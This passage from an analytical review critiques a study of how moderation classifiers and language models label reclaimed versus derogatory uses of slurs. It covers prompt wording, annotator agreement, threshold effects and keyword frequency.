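- The general-purpose models are old. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 all date from 2024, and the experiment includes none of the leading models of 2026.
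- WildGuard was designed to judge requests that people send to a chatbot, and a tweet isn't a request. Its result shows that it is unsuitable for this job, which is worth knowing if a platform is considering it, but it says little about language models in general.
- LlamaGuard 3 reports whether a text is safe and, if not, which hazard category it falls into, but not whether a slur is reclaimed. Chance and Chang counted "unsafe" as "derogatory", although a post can use a slur in a reclaimed way and still be unsafe for another reason. In practice, nearly all of LlamaGuard's flags were for hate, so this probably matters less than it might.
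- The paper describes Omni-Moderation as a system that returns scores, but also reports written answers from it. It's unclear how the researchers obtained these.
- Almost half of the posts (141 of 300) come from DynaHate, whose annotators wrote posts to fool a classifier. For the b-word it is 65 of 100. So the collection is harder than ordinary social media, and for many of the posts there was never a real author whose group membership could settle the meaning.

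The basic prompt also didn't mention the author, while the annotators had assumed that the author belonged to the group, so the two tasks were somewhat different. Some of the disagreement would probably remain if the tasks matched, but we can't tell from the experiment how much.

### Changing the instructions

A model that flags reclaimed slurs may do better if its instructions say that reclaimed uses are allowed. ShieldGemma takes a written policy as input and returns the probability that a post violates it, so this is easy to test. Its standard hate speech policy explicitly prohibits racial slurs. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

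This looks like a large improvement, but the added statement lowered the scores of both kinds of post:

| | Average change, reclaimed uses | Average change, derogatory uses |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| The n-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| The b-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a drop of 0.13 changes the labels of only those posts that scored between 0.5 and 0.63. Most of the posts were reclaimed uses, and ShieldGemma had flagged too many of them, so lowering every score corrects more labels than it makes wrong. Raising the threshold would have a similar effect. Labeling every post "reclaimed" would give an F1 of about 0.74, well above 0.64, so the gain in F1 isn't evidence that ShieldGemma got better at distinguishing the two uses.

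Chance and Chang conclude that it hadn't, which is convincing for the n-word and the b-word. But across all three slurs, the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, so the statement may have helped a little with the f-word. They don't report a measure that is independent of the threshold, such as the AUC before and after the change, which would settle this.

The general-purpose models and Omni-Moderation received a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told them to assume that the author belonged to the group. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation, and fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. The gains could come from the assumption about the author rather than from the definitions.

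The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations, which repeated words from the prompt such as "camaraderie" and "pride". Explanations for both labels used the definitions' wording. For example, "reclamatory" became the most characteristic word in explanations of why an n-word post was derogatory.

The exception for offensive but not hateful statements in *A Modular Taxonomy* involved a similar trade-off. It cut Mistral-7B's error rate on misleading but harmless HateCheck posts from 35% to 23%, but raised its error rate on two groups of hateful posts from about 20% to 29%. An exception in the instructions can also make a model less likely to flag posts that the exception doesn't cover.

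### How much the annotators agree

A system can only agree with a community's judgment if there is one. For IYKYK, Chance and colleagues recruited annotators through organisations for Black, queer and women researchers in AI and machine learning, and between six and nine people judged each set of posts. Their agreement was low on every question:

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
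| Is the slur reclaimed, if the author belongs to the group? | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Should a system report it, if the author belongs to the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Should a system report it, if the author doesn't? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

The labels in *Policy Over Purpose* are answers to the question in the first row. For the n-word, annotators agreed no more than they would have by labelling at random. A majority vote on such answers is close to arbitrary, so we can't learn much from a system's failure to match it. The systems' performance followed the same order as the annotators' agreement, from best on the b-word to worst on the n-word. Chance and Chang see the poor n-word results as a sign that these systems understand Black users' language least. That may well be true, but unreliable labels would produce the same pattern.

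Some of the disagreement comes from missing context. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a tweet saying that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad", because one connected it with Beyoncé and the other found it nonsensical. In other cases the annotators mostly agreed and Perspective was plainly wrong. It gave a high identity-attack score to "Smoking 20 f*gs at once is insanity", where "f*gs" is British slang for cigarettes. It also gave a high score to a post that strung slurs together to mock the way neo-Nazis talk.

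So the labels are reliable enough to show errors on homonyms and obvious quotations, but not to rank systems on reclaimed uses of the n-word. WildGuard flags everything in that comparison, and this is one of the few results there that hardly depend on the labels.

### Does keyword frequency explain these errors?

Results for individual slurs in the 2021 BERT models suggest that the labels mattered more than the word counts. Researchers can't compare the two directly using the tests of prompted language models. Nobody fine-tuned these models on Davidson or Founta for the tests, and most of their training data isn't public, so researchers can't count how often a slur appeared in it or how often the surrounding text was hateful.

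The limited indirect evidence doesn't favour frequency alone. The b-word is so widely accepted in the United States that restaurants and cosmetics use it in their names, so it is probably the most common of the three slurs in general text. If frequent exposure were enough to cause false positives, the b-word should have the most, but the systems handled it best. Models may have been trained on many harmless uses of it, which would fit an explanation based on association, but the result could also be due to annotators agreeing more about this word.

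The wording of the policy is another possible cause. ShieldGemma's policy names racial slurs, so a system that flags a friendly use of the n-word may be following it. Models can interpret policies very literally. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* gave Hy4 a definition of hate speech that didn't list immigrants as a protected group, and Hy4 began to miss hateful posts about immigrants that it had previously caught, citing the omission as the reason. But wording can't explain every case. LlamaGuard's policy prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, which a reclaimed slur normally doesn't do, yet LlamaGuard still flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates.

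Reclaimed slurs are probably hard to classify largely because classifiers get only the text, with no information about its author. Annotators often changed their minds about whether a system should report a post when they imagined a different author. Missing author information can't explain errors on counterspeech in HateCheck, where "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" is harmless whoever writes it.

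Training a model to avoid harmful content could also teach it to treat slurs and hateful phrases as warning signs. Word frequency and association would then matter again, but in safety training data that outsiders can't inspect. MiniMax's flagging of quoted hate would fit this explanation. Comparing moderation systems with the general-purpose models they are based on provides little support for it, because moderation training helped only sometimes. But the general-purpose models had probably had safety training too, so the comparison can't show how a model without any would behave.

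A more direct test would be to take harmless posts that a current model flags and replace only the slur, once with a neutral word and once with a rarer slur for the same group. If the neutral word removed the flag, the slur must have contributed to it. If the rarer slur also removed it, a likely reason would be how often the common slur appeared in the model's training data. Harris and colleagues tried the neutral-word replacement with BERT and swear words, but none of these studies did it with a language model from 2025 or 2026.
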